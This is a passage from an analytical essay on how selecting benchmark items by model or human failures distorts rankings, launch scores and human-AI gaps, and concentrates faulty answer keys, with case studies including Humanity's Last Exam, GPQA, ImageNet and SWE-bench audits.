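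On BigCodeBench, doubling the panel roughly halved the penalty. The penalty multiplied by the panel size stayed between 32 and 38 for panels of 4 to 96 models. On MMLU, this product rose from 39 at 4 models to 66 at 64, so enlarging the panel helped less. Larger random panels also contained more models from the same line. When Li replaced a member together with its relatives, the MMLU penalty at 64 models was about 1.7 points, compared with 1.0 when only the member was replaced. The part of the penalty that came from relatives did not shrink along with the member's own part.

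Some of this penalty could be regression to the mean. Li checked this with BigCodeBench, which presents every task both with detailed documentation for the code and with a short instruction in plain language. Panels of eight models voted using their answers to the detailed version, and Li then scored the members on both versions. They lost 4.05 points on the detailed version and 1.24 on the short one. The scores of ten models outside the panel barely changed, so the members' excess loss on the short version was 1.22 points. Across panel sizes from 4 to 64, and with either format used for voting, about a third of the penalty carried over to the other format.

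If a builder rescores the panel on new answers, the penalty should therefore be smaller, but probably not zero. The one-third figure may not apply when models retry an identical prompt, because a retry is more like the original than a reworded task is. Li couldn't test this with only one stored run per model and format.

The penalty also affected models that did not vote. For each of seven model lines, Li compared eight-model panels that included four models from the line with panels that kept one of those four and replaced the other three with similarly able models from other lines. Relative to comparable models from unaffected lines, models from the line that were on neither panel scored 0.66 points worse on the items chosen by the panel with four models from their line (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80). Li detected a disadvantage for six of the seven lines, each below one point. The estimate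 for the seventh, Mistral, was 0.40 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

It makes sense that models related to those used for filtering rank lower afterwards, because model families differ in which questions they get wrong. Li cites a study by Lee and colleagues that compared descendants of Llama and Qwen with the same total scores. In five of six benchmarks, more than a third of the questions strongly favoured one of the two families. A filtering panel made up largely of Llama models will keep more of the questions that Llama models in particular get wrong.

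Effects of one to four points matter when the leading models' scores are close. To build *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) started with 599 bookkeeping tasks set in simulated companies. They scored each company by how well three models did on its 16 hardest tasks and kept the ten companies with the lowest scores. Two of the three models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are also on the leaderboard, where Claude Opus 4.8 is fourth with 48.0%, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol with 51.5%.

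Li's proof doesn't cover this case, because Benchek and colleagues ranked companies by average score instead of counting votes on each task. The third model on their panel was GPT-5.5, which is related to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the filter may have penalized both competitors. A penalty as large as the one Li measured could explain the gap between them, but it isn't possible to tell from the published scores whether it does. Filtering whole companies may weaken the effect, since each company is kept or removed based on its average score over many tasks, while using a panel of only three models would tend to strengthen it.

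### Did released benchmarks change the order?

A penalty can exist without changing the models' ranking, so Li compared how models ranked on the items kept from several benchmarks with how they ranked on all the original items. Because a small subset can reorder models by chance, Li also counted how many pairs changed order in random subsets of the same size. A reversal counts as established only if one model is clearly ahead on the full set and the other is clearly ahead on the kept items, after allowing for the number of pairs compared.

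| Kept part | What decided which items stayed | Pairs of systems | Pairs that changed order | Range in random subsets | Established reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | A rule about the scope of the task | 276 | 4 | 1–9 | 0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Human review | 276 | 2 | 0–6 | 0 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | Model results, among other criteria | 11,628 | 935 | 615–975 | 0 |
| MMLU questions kept in MMLU-Pro | A panel vote, then expert review | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 | 0 |

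The results for SWE-bench Lite and Verified are reassuring about those two tests, but they provide little evidence about filtering on model performance, because neither test used it. BigCodeBench-Hard is the relevant coding case. Its 935 changes of order fall within the range for random subsets, so there is no sign that its difficulty rule changed the ranking more than shrinking the benchmark at random would have.

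But BigCodeBench-Hard has only 148 tasks, so it can detect only large reversals. If two models get different results on 30% of the tasks, the margin of error on the gap between them is about nine points either way, and correcting for more than 11,000 comparisons widens it. If a model lost four points because its own vote helped remove tasks, it could swap places with a neighbouring model without producing an established reversal. The count of changed pairs is also a crude measure, because it mixes any panel members with a much larger number of models that never voted.

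MMLU-Pro provides a more sensitive test because it keeps 6,580 of the original MMLU questions. With the same 30% disagreement, the margin of error for one pair is about 1.3 points. In this test, 261 pairs changed order, far more than in random subsets, but none of the changes was an established reversal. Most of the excess came from weak systems. Li looked at 31 systems that had no connection to the panel and scored below 40% on the full set of questions. On the kept questions, they scored between 24.2% and 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Models that all score this close to guessing can change places for no meaningful reason.

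Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range of 1 to 8 expected from random subsets of questions. This is good evidence that the filter largely preserved the order of the stronger systems, though Li chose the 30% cutoff after seeing the results. It is weaker evidence about the panel models, because at most five of the 35 systems were on the panel.

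The result changed when Li added 79 systems descended from the panel models. There were now 36 established reversals, and in every one, the system that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2-7B or Llama-2-13B. Harder questions alone don't seem to explain this. Li compared the kept questions with random sets of questions that had the same subjects, similar estimated difficulty and the same mix of correct answer letters. Of 770 pairs containing a Llama-2-7B descendant and an unconnected system, 315 changed order on the kept questions, compared with 34 to 44 on the random sets.

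Li also estimated the penalty for five of the eight panel models directly. On the kept questions, they scored an average of 1.68 points lower than expected from unconnected systems of similar overall accuracy (95% interval 1.39 to 1.97). None of 53,130 groups of five drawn from other systems had an average shortfall as large. The effect varied widely, from a loss of 5.36 points for Llama-2-13B to a gain of 1.06 for Yi-6B. Without Llama-2-13B, the average loss would be about 0.8 points.

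The evidence from the finished benchmark is less clear. On MMLU-Pro's own versions of the questions, which have up to ten options, Li estimated a similar penalty of 1.57 points for six panel models. But about 14% of comparison groups had a shortfall at least that large, so the penalty could reflect ordinary differences between systems.

The pattern suggests that the Llama-2 models' four votes were the cause, but Li does not conclude that the panel was responsible. The release doesn't identify which questions the vote removed and which the later expert review removed, and the kept questions remained slightly harder than the matched sets. The votes are not public either, so Li used other runs of the same models, which would probably show a smaller penalty than the answers used in the vote.

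A recent coding benchmark shows a much larger change in ranking, for reasons that are harder to identify. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on 642 software repair tasks and on a Hard split of 51, selected using model failures and an expert audit. Gemini 3.8 Flash beats Claude Sonnet 5 by 94.9% to 93.2% on the full set but loses by 58.8% to 88.2% on the Hard split. Of Gemini's 33 failures, 21 are in the Hard split and 12 are among the other 591 tasks. Of Sonnet's 44 failures, only 6 are in the Hard split and 38 are among the other tasks.

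Each model is clearly better on one part of the benchmark, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The two models might have different strengths, with the Hard split testing more of Sonnet's. The selection might also have caused the difference, if failures by Gemini or similar models helped determine the split and failures by Sonnet did not. The two systems also used different agent software. Rebuilding the split without using either model's failures would help separate these explanations.

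### A filter that could favour the panel

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. Liu and colleagues began with 3,350 harmful questions and kept the 1,935 that at least two of five models refused to answer. Refusing is the correct response here, so the filter kept questions that panel models handled well. Li's argument therefore applies in reverse. A panel model's own vote brings in questions that it refuses and removes questions that it answers, so the vote cannot lower that model's refusal rate on the kept questions.

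Liu and colleagues looked for such an advantage and concluded that the differences they saw were more consistent with the models' actual safety. Only Claude Sonnet 4 had both voted in the filter and taken the final test. It scored 9.06 out of 10 for safety, below the 9.36 of Claude Opus 4.1, which had not voted. This comparison is weak evidence against an advantage, because Opus may be the safer model, and Sonnet could have gained half a point from the filter and still scored lower.

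They also compared 15 models from the five developer families represented in the filter with three models from other families. The 15 scored about 1.1 points higher on average, but a test that treated each model as one observation found no significant difference (p = 0.30). With only three models for comparison, the test could probably detect only a very large effect. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 2.11 points, so the advantage could be negligible or substantial.

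Most of the difference came from the Claude and GPT models. Models from the other three families averaged 5.96, slightly below the comparison group's 6.17, and Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against a general advantage. It is evidence against a large benefit shared equally by all five families, but it can't rule out a smaller shared benefit, or one limited to the families whose refusals determined which questions were kept.

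Rewriting the questions after filtering may also have weakened any advantage the filter created. Liu and colleagues used other models to turn each question into a conversation that gradually leads up to the harmful request, so the tested models did not face the prompts that the panel had voted on. In a separate check for favouritism, Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations written by Claude than on those written by other models, after adjusting for question difficulty. This is evidence against an advantage from familiar writing, but it doesn't measure the filter's effect. A direct test would repeat the filtering with another model in place of Claude Sonnet 4 and compare Sonnet's scores on the two sets of questions.

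## What do near-zero launch scores and large human leads show?

A near-zero launch score shows that a benchmark's builders found questions that current models fail. It is poor evidence of how often models fail across the subject, because the builders discarded the questions that models got right. A large human lead is similarly weak evidence if the builders kept only questions that people had already answered correctly. These filters also set the baseline for measuring progress, so part of the first rise in scores can come from the filter rather than from better models.

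### The filter behind Humanity's Last Exam

The fullest account of how the exam was built is *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper that appeared in *Nature*. The process had four steps:

1. A contributor entered a question with its answer and a written solution. An automatic check put the question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also to o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image.
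2. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could pass with one model right, to allow for a lucky guess.
3. Reviewers with graduate degrees graded the roughly 13,000 questions that passed and helped contributors improve them. About 6,000 candidates remained.
4. Organisers and expert reviewers chose the final questions. They published most of these and kept a private set, to check later whether models had merely learned the public ones.

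The paper's main text words the multiple-choice rule differently, requiring the models to do worse on average than random guessing. For a five-option question without an image, the two versions agree, since one success among six models is 17%, below the 20% expected from guessing. If the question has an image, only four models are tested, so one success is 25% and the question would fail the main text's version.

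The filter also shaped how people wrote questions. Phan and colleagues offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, they encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding answer choices. Contributors therefore had a reason and a way to look for wordings that made these particular models fail.

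After the release, the organisers filtered the questions again. They looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with web search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. They also removed questions with errors that readers had reported, and added replacements from a reserve. Phan and colleagues fixed the public set at 2,500 questions in April 2025 and found that scores were similar to those on the earlier version.

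The logs allow a rough comparison between the original pool and the finished exam. In roughly 80% of the logged attempts, the models did too well for the question to pass. This figure isn't any single model's score on the pool, because one correct model out of six was enough to reject an exact-answer question. Some attempts may also have been revisions of earlier ones, and nobody had reviewed the answer keys. Still, the result is very different from the single-digit scores that the same models received on the finished exam.

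### Scores just above zero

On the final questions, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. All four had been used to filter the questions, so they had already failed nearly all of them once, at least in their original wording. A model's answers vary between attempts, and some of those first failures were bad luck.

Multiple-choice questions make this easy to see. Suppose six models know nothing about a five-option question and each guesses at random. The chance that at most one guesses correctly is

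0.8⁶ + 6 × 0.2 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 66%.

About two thirds of such questions would pass the filter, and on a fresh attempt each model would still get 20% of them right. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the exam, so a model that guessed on all of them and failed everything else could score up to about 5%, which is more than GPT-4o scored. Real models can do worse than guessing, because a contributor can write a wrong option that models tend to choose.

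We can therefore infer little about what models know from differences of a few points at this level. The *Nature* paper likewise warns that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress". It also acknowledges that the low scores are partly by design.

### How a filter can exaggerate progress

Suppose a builder has a pool of 1,000 questions and filters them with one attempt by model A. Model B is exactly as good as A over the whole pool but tends to miss different questions. Model C is better than both.

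| Type of question | In the pool | A's chance of success | B's chance | C's chance | Kept after A's attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for all three | 500 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50 |
| A's blind spot | 100 | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| B's blind spot | 100 | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10 |
| Hard for all three | 300 | 10% | 10% | 30% | 270 |
| **Expected score on the pool** | | **58%** | **58%** | **72%** | |

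The filter keeps 420 questions. A's recorded score on them is zero because they are the ones it failed. On a second run, A would solve 90 of them on average, or 21%. B would solve 154 on average, or 37%. Someone who saw only the filtered scores of 0%, 21% and 37%, in that order, might think that models were improving quickly, although both models score 58% on the pool.

C's expected score on the 420 filtered questions is 216, or 51%. C leads A by 14 points on the pool, but on the filtered set it leads A's second attempt by 30 points and A's recorded zero by 51. Part of the larger gap is legitimate, because a test made mostly of hard questions gives a better model more chances to outperform a weaker one. The rest comes from comparing C with the one model whose failures were used to select the questions.

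The size of these effects depends on the filter. Filtering with several models removes more of the questions that a single model fails by chance or because of a blind spot the others don't share. A later model can still gain by lacking a blind spot that the whole panel shared, but learning to answer questions that every earlier model failed is a real improvement.

### How much of the exam's rise was real?

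Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose far above the launch range within two years. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a score of 26.6% for deep research, an OpenAI agent that gathers information for five to thirty minutes. The previous leaders had scored about 9%. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports a record of 48.4% as of 12 February 2026. In May 2026, the top score was 46.4% on the leaderboard run by Scale AI, which built the exam with the Center for AI Safety. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had measured 55.5% by August.

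| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% |
| February 2025 | OpenAI deep research | 26.6% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% |
| By August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% |

These figures don't form a single controlled series, because different organisations ran the tests and Deep research was tested on an earlier version with more than 3,000 questions. In the first version of their paper, Phan and colleagues wrote that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, but according to Live Science's figures, they did so slightly later.

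The launch results help bound how much the filter contributed. The four panel models that Phan and colleagues scored got between 2.7% and 8.0% on a fresh attempt, which is roughly how much a model gained by retrying questions it had failed by chance. Models outside the panel would also benefit from having different blind spots, but that benefit looks small at launch. Grok 2 scored 3.0%, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 6.6%, and DeepSeek-R1 8.5% on only the questions without images. o3-mini scored highest, with 13.4% on the same text-only questions.

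Scores in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) weakly suggest a blind-spot effect. Llama 3.2 90B, which was not used in the filter, scored 5.5%, while o1-mini, which was, scored 4.1%. The margins of error are 0.9 and 0.8 points, so the true difference could be small. The previous section described larger studies of what panel models lose.

Together, chance failures and different blind spots probably account for around ten points of a later model's score. This estimate is rough because the models outside the panel also differed in ability. Better models are the most likely explanation for the rest, which is more than 40 of Claude Fable 5's 55.5 points. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) offers separate evidence of improvement, citing AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid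 motion. The choice of exam questions could not have produced that result, and it is relevant here because mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam.

Some of the rise could also come from exposure to the questions, which have been public since early 2025. The *Nature* paper lists later models separately for this reason. Scores on the private set would help measure the effect, but as of August 2025 Scale AI was not reporting any.

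### The missing human score

Live Science puts human experts at around 90% on the exam in their own fields, and *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, gives an average above 90%. Either figure puts humans more than 80 points ahead of a launch score of 8%. But the *Nature* paper reports no human exam score. Its closest figure is an estimate that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions, which measures the quality of the answer key.

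The exam's design built in a human lead. Each question's writer supplied the answer, and the question was kept only if the models failed it. The writer would get that question right by definition, but hardly anyone could answer questions in all of the exam's hundred or more subjects. A 90% score for experts "in their respective domains" combines the answers of many specialists, each working only on questions that suit them, while a model's score covers every subject. This may be the right comparison for someone deciding whether to consult a model or a specialist, but it doesn't show that any individual would beat the model on the exam.

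### Selecting on human results

Other benchmarks use human results directly in their selection rules. BIG-Bench Hard, which Suzgun and colleagues released in 2022, consists of 23 tasks from a larger collection called BIG-Bench. The best model had already outperformed the average human rater on 65% of tasks in the full collection. Suzgun and colleagues kept only tasks on which no earlier model had outperformed the average rater, so that share was zero by definition in BIG-Bench Hard.

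A rule like this can create a human lead even where none exists. Suppose a model and the average rater are equally good at every task, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, about what one would expect from a test of 100 questions. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation *s* of about 7.1 points. If a builder keeps only the tasks on which people came out ahead, their average lead is

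*s* × √(2/π) ≈ 5.6 points.

This lead would disappear on a fresh test of both sides. On many BIG-Bench Hard tasks, the real human lead was larger, but it also depended on how the questions were asked. In the same paper that introduced the benchmark, Suzgun and colleagues prompted models to write out their reasoning before answering, and PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks and Codex on 17. This was a real gain from better prompting. By 2024, Anthropic was reporting 93% on the benchmark for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

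GPQA (Rein et al., 2023) is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its filter uses only human results. Experts in the field attempted each question, and so did skilled people from other fields, who had web access. The hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions that the experts got right and most non-experts got wrong, with some allowance for experts who recognised their mistake afterwards.

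Suppose every question is equally hard, with experts having an 80% chance of solving it and non-experts a 50% chance. The builder asks two experts and three non-experts, then keeps a question if both experts are right and at most one non-expert is. On the kept questions, the experts' recorded score is 100% and the non-experts' is 25% on average. The filter has widened the gap from 30 points to 75. If new experts and non-experts answered the same questions, the gap would average 30 points again.

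The actual change was smaller but still large. On all GPQA questions, experts scored 65% and non-experts 34%, a gap of 31 points. On Diamond, the same people's answers gave about 81% and 22%, a gap of 59 points. Some of that increase is legitimate, because the rule also removes questions with bad answer keys, which lower experts' scores unfairly. But new experts recruited by OpenAI in 2024 scored about 70% on Diamond, so some of the increase is luck.

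This affected a widely reported comparison between OpenAI's o1 and human experts. The model scored about 77% on Diamond, higher than the new experts but lower than the 81% scored by the experts whose answers had helped select the questions. The new experts are the fairer baseline, since neither their answers nor o1's had influenced the selection. The choice of baseline no longer changes the result for leading models, which passed 90% in late 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond among its legacy tests.

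ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation released in 2025, includes only puzzles that at least two people solved within two attempts. This rule depends only on human results. It supports the claim that people can solve the puzzles, but it also guarantees that the human panel as a whole scores 100%. The average participant scored about 60%. A model that scored 4%, roughly the best result at launch, trailed the panel by 96 points and the average participant by about 56.

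The rule can also admit puzzles that most people fail. If ten people try a puzzle and each has a 30% chance of solving it, the chance that at least two succeed is 85%. By February 2026, Google was reporting 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, well above the average participant but still below the 100% that the rule guarantees the panel.

### A filter that barely lowers scores

Selecting on AI failures does not always produce a low score. Kelly and colleagues wanted to measure how reliably models handle tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They tried each candidate prompt four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one error occurred. Reviewers also had to judge that people could solve it easily and that a failure would look absurd. Each final task is a family of four related prompts built from a prompt that passed.

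A filter that requires only one error in twenty attempts is easy to pass. If every model has a 95% chance of solving a prompt, the chance of at least one error is 64%, so most such prompts would pass. Almost none would pass the rule for exact answers in Humanity's Last Exam, which requires all the models to fail. Accordingly, the five best models in Kelly and colleagues' tests scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family.

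These failures are real, and they matter to anyone who needs a model to be right every time. But they don't measure the failure rate on easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues discarded prompts that no panel model failed, so the remaining prompts should produce more errors than a random sample of equally easy ones. The human side of the comparison also starts from reviewers' judgement that a prompt is easy, which is weaker evidence of a human lead than a measured score would be.

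### What the builders say these tests are for

The builders of hard benchmarks can reply that they were not trying to estimate average ability. Phan and colleagues wanted a test with room to show improvement, and for that purpose it makes sense to discard questions that models already answer. Later results support this defence, since the exam still had room to distinguish models after the best score had risen from 8% to more than 50%. Artificial Analysis has since replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions divided equally between reasoning and knowledge.

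The reply also works if a low score is taken to mean only that these particular questions remain unsolved. It works less well for the conclusion in the *Nature* paper's abstract that low accuracy highlights "a marked gap" between models and the expert human frontier. There may well have been such a gap in early 2025, but the builders had required models to fail the questions, so low accuracy on those questions could not show its size. To measure the gap, they would have needed to give people and models the same questions, chosen without regard to how either had performed.

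High scores on a filtered exam are easier to interpret. If the filter has made the questions harder than the pool as a whole, a model that does well on them would probably do at least as well on the pool, unless it had learned the answers in advance. Phan and colleagues say that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed academic questions, but not the ability to carry out research independently.

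Papers introducing new benchmarks still present low scores as a mark of quality. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduces a test of work in fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity, and calls it "a true frontier-level benchmark" because the best model scores just 12%. That score could mean that models are bad at most of the work in those fields. It could equally come from selecting the tasks they fail, or from grading that gives no credit for a nearly complete job.

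## Why do questions that models fail so often turn out to be faulty?

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because it is faulty, with a wrong answer key, ambiguous wording or a test that rejects correct work. Selecting the questions that models fail therefore also selects faulty ones. As models improve, they fail fewer sound questions but still fail most of the faulty ones, so faulty questions make up a growing share of the failures. In recent audits of coding and physics benchmarks, experts found that most of the failed questions they checked were faulty.

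### Two causes of the same failure

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 50 are faulty. A model solves 90% of the 950 sound items but only 5% of the faulty ones, when it happens to match a wrong answer key or guess what a badly written test checks for. On average it fails 95 sound items and 47.5 faulty ones, so faulty items make up a third of its failures even though they are only 5% of the benchmark.

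| Success on sound items | Sound items failed | Faulty items failed | Faulty share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 380 | 47.5 | 11% |
| 90% | 95 | 47.5 | 33% |
| 98% | 19 | 47.5 | 71% |
| 99.5% | 4.75 | 47.5 | 91% |

Failure is a collider because a question's difficulty and its faults can both cause it. Even if difficulty and faults are unrelated across the whole pool, an easy question that the model fails is probably faulty, because difficulty is unlikely to explain the failure.

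Every row has the same number of faulty items, and only the number of sound items the model fails changes. If a builder keeps only the items the 98% model failed, to make a harder test, about seven in ten of them will be faulty. A later model that solves every sound item and 5% of the faulty ones would score only 32% on that test. Someone who didn't know about the faults would conclude that the model still had a lot of room to improve.

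The bottom row of the table is realistic for some current benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to check questions from three benchmarks based on published exercises and exams. The physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. They blamed the model in four of the 152 cases. In the other 148, the question or its key was defective, or the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer. In one case, the key gave the tension in a rope as √6P/18, and the grader gave zero to the model's equivalent answer, P/(3√6).

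### Wrong labels in a set of photographs

Measuring how strongly a filter concentrates faults requires checking every item in the pool, including the ones the filter removes. Researchers have done this for ImageNet, a test in which a model must say which of 1,000 object classes a photograph shows. In two separate projects, people relabeled its 50,000 validation photographs. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used this relabeling to see what different filters would let through.

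11.1% of ImageNet's original labels are wrong according to the relabelling that Guo treats as the main standard. The share rises to 28% among the photographs that one older model, a ResNet-50, gets wrong, and to 61% among the 1,892 photographs that 66 models all get wrong, or 69% by the other relabelling.

Even among the correctly labelled photographs in this last group, many are unsuitable for a benchmark because they show several objects, so a model can name something that is really there and still be marked wrong. Only 11% of the group are correctly labelled photographs of a single object in which no model named anything present.

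Guo expresses the relationship as

faulty share of kept items = faulty share of pool × (share of faulty items kept ÷ share of all items kept).

In the 1,000-item example, the faulty share of the kept items is 5% × (95% ÷ 14.25%), or 33%. If a stricter filter halved the number of kept items without losing any faulty ones, that share would double. In Guo's data it rose about 1.4-fold with each halving, so each step removed roughly 30% of the mislabelled photographs but a larger proportion of the others.

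Released benchmarks have this problem to different degrees. ImageNet-Hard was built from images that a model failed to classify in all of 324 zoomed crops. After 2,280 images with debatable labels were removed, an estimated 14.7% of the remaining labels were still bad. Guo finds that 32% of the benchmark's photographs from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers.

ImageNet-A, which its builders filtered with a ResNet-50, seems to have about the same share of wrong labels as ImageNet as a whole. One annotator, who didn't see any model's answers, found wrong labels on 10% of the photographs that could be judged, but this estimate is loose because the annotator couldn't decide on 60 of the 200 photographs. But when Guo applied a version of the ImageNet-A filter to ImageNet's own photographs, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24.1%. ImageNet-A's builders had people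 pick out clear photographs of single objects after the filtering, which probably removed many of the faults.

Faults explain only part of the difficulty. Guo took the photographs that at least 50 of the 66 models got wrong and tested 36 other models on them. These models averaged 22% accuracy. On the 444 photographs that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled class, they averaged 44%, so they still got 56% wrong.

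Wrong labels may also explain part of the annotator disagreement that Phang and colleagues found among the items AFLite kept. In the two sentence-pair datasets, five people had labelled each item, and they agreed less on the kept items as the adversary got stronger. On the items AFLite removed in its first pass, agreement was high whichever model served as the adversary. But Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the low-agreement items were mislabelled, truly ambiguous or hard enough to trip up careless annotators. They expected that filtering with several adversaries would not solve this problem, since it appeared with all of them.

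### The answer key of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that leading models had failed, and this filter could let in many faulty ones. As a rough calculation, if 5% of the 70,000 or so logged attempts were faulty and all of those passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that got through, or 27%. Expert reviewers then had to find the faulty questions, but they did not have to verify a question's full solution if this would take more than five minutes.

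In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of 321 chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Using human experts and its own AI tools, it estimated that 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points, conflicted directly with peer-reviewed research (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the key says oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of oganesson, and they predict it would be a solid. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models would fail, and released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

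Phan and colleagues responded with their own review. For biology, chemistry and health questions, they found that experts disagreed with the official answer about 18% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the exam as a whole. They argued that this is normal for expert-level datasets and that physicians often disagree about complex health topics. They also found that if a single dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question, the 18% rises to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. The two sides therefore disagree less about the questions than about how much doubt should count as an error. Even the lower figure is a serious problem for a test on which a few points separated the leading models.

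The most thorough audit of the exam covers all 2,500 public questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts judge each question and its answer, compared the answer key with eight attempts by each of several models, and left the decision to a second group of experts. The second group certified 668 questions unchanged. For questions that seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and the second group chose or combined them, producing 1,143 repaired questions. The remaining 689 are uncertain because the reviewers lacked the expertise, evidence or assumptions needed to settle them.

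More than 668 questions were usable, because some of the repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. The scores give a better idea of how many faults matter. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the text-only questions whose statement or answer had changed, and 10 points on the text-only exam as a whole, from 33.4% to 43.3%. If the whole gain came from the corrected questions, they make up about 26% of the text-only exam. Most of the other models' results imply a similar share. Overall, Zhai and colleagues report average gains of 7 to 10 points.

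### Tests that reject working code

In coding benchmarks, the tests that check a program serve as the answer key. SWE-bench takes its tasks from real bug reports and feature requests. The model receives the report or request along with the existing code, writes a change, and passes if the change satisfies hidden tests. The software's developers wrote those tests to check one particular solution, so a different solution that works equally well may fail them.

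OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and the 500 that seemed sound became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company returned to the benchmark in February 2026 because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

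They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the task never mentioned. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails immediately.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

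These percentages correspond to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, so the record of 80.9% may have left very little room for real improvement. Each of the 82 tasks had passed review by three experts in 2024. Such faults are hard to spot by reading a task, but much easier once a good solution has failed.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro, which it later audited as well. The best models' scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgement, which confirmed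 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best model's score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, but by the two counts only 531 or 482 tasks are free of known faults, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, and perhaps more than 100. Some of these have tests so weak that incomplete work can pass. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement from the surrounding code or may have memorized the answer.

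### When success is the suspicious result

If a task's tests require something the task never states, a model is unlikely to pass unless it has seen the solution. Passing such a task is therefore evidence of contamination, meaning that the test material, or something that reveals its answers, was in the model's training data.

Suppose there are 100 nearly impossible tasks and a model has seen the solutions to 20 of them. It solves 60% of the ones it has seen, or 12, and 2% of the other 80, or 1.6. If it solves one of these tasks, the chance that it had seen the solution is 12 out of 13.6, or 88%. Now suppose there are 100 ordinary tasks, again with 20 seen, and the model solves 95% of the seen ones, or 19, and 80% of the rest, or 64. If it solves one of these, the chance that it had seen the solution is 19 out of 83, or 23%, barely more than the 20% of all the tasks that it had seen.

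OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its auditors considered almost impossible. One required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that this parameter was added around version 4.1 of Django, the software being repaired. This is good evidence that the model's training data included information about the later release, but that information could have come from Django's public documentation rather than the benchmark task. A model might also guess some unstated names from the conventions of the existing code, and the auditors may have been wrong to call some of the 31 tasks nearly impossible. Even so, 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, about as large as the six-month rise in the record score.

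OpenAI then looked for contamination directly. It had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns about each task, to draw out details they could only have memorised. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. GPT-5 could see the solutions, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't given too much away. The probes show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores.

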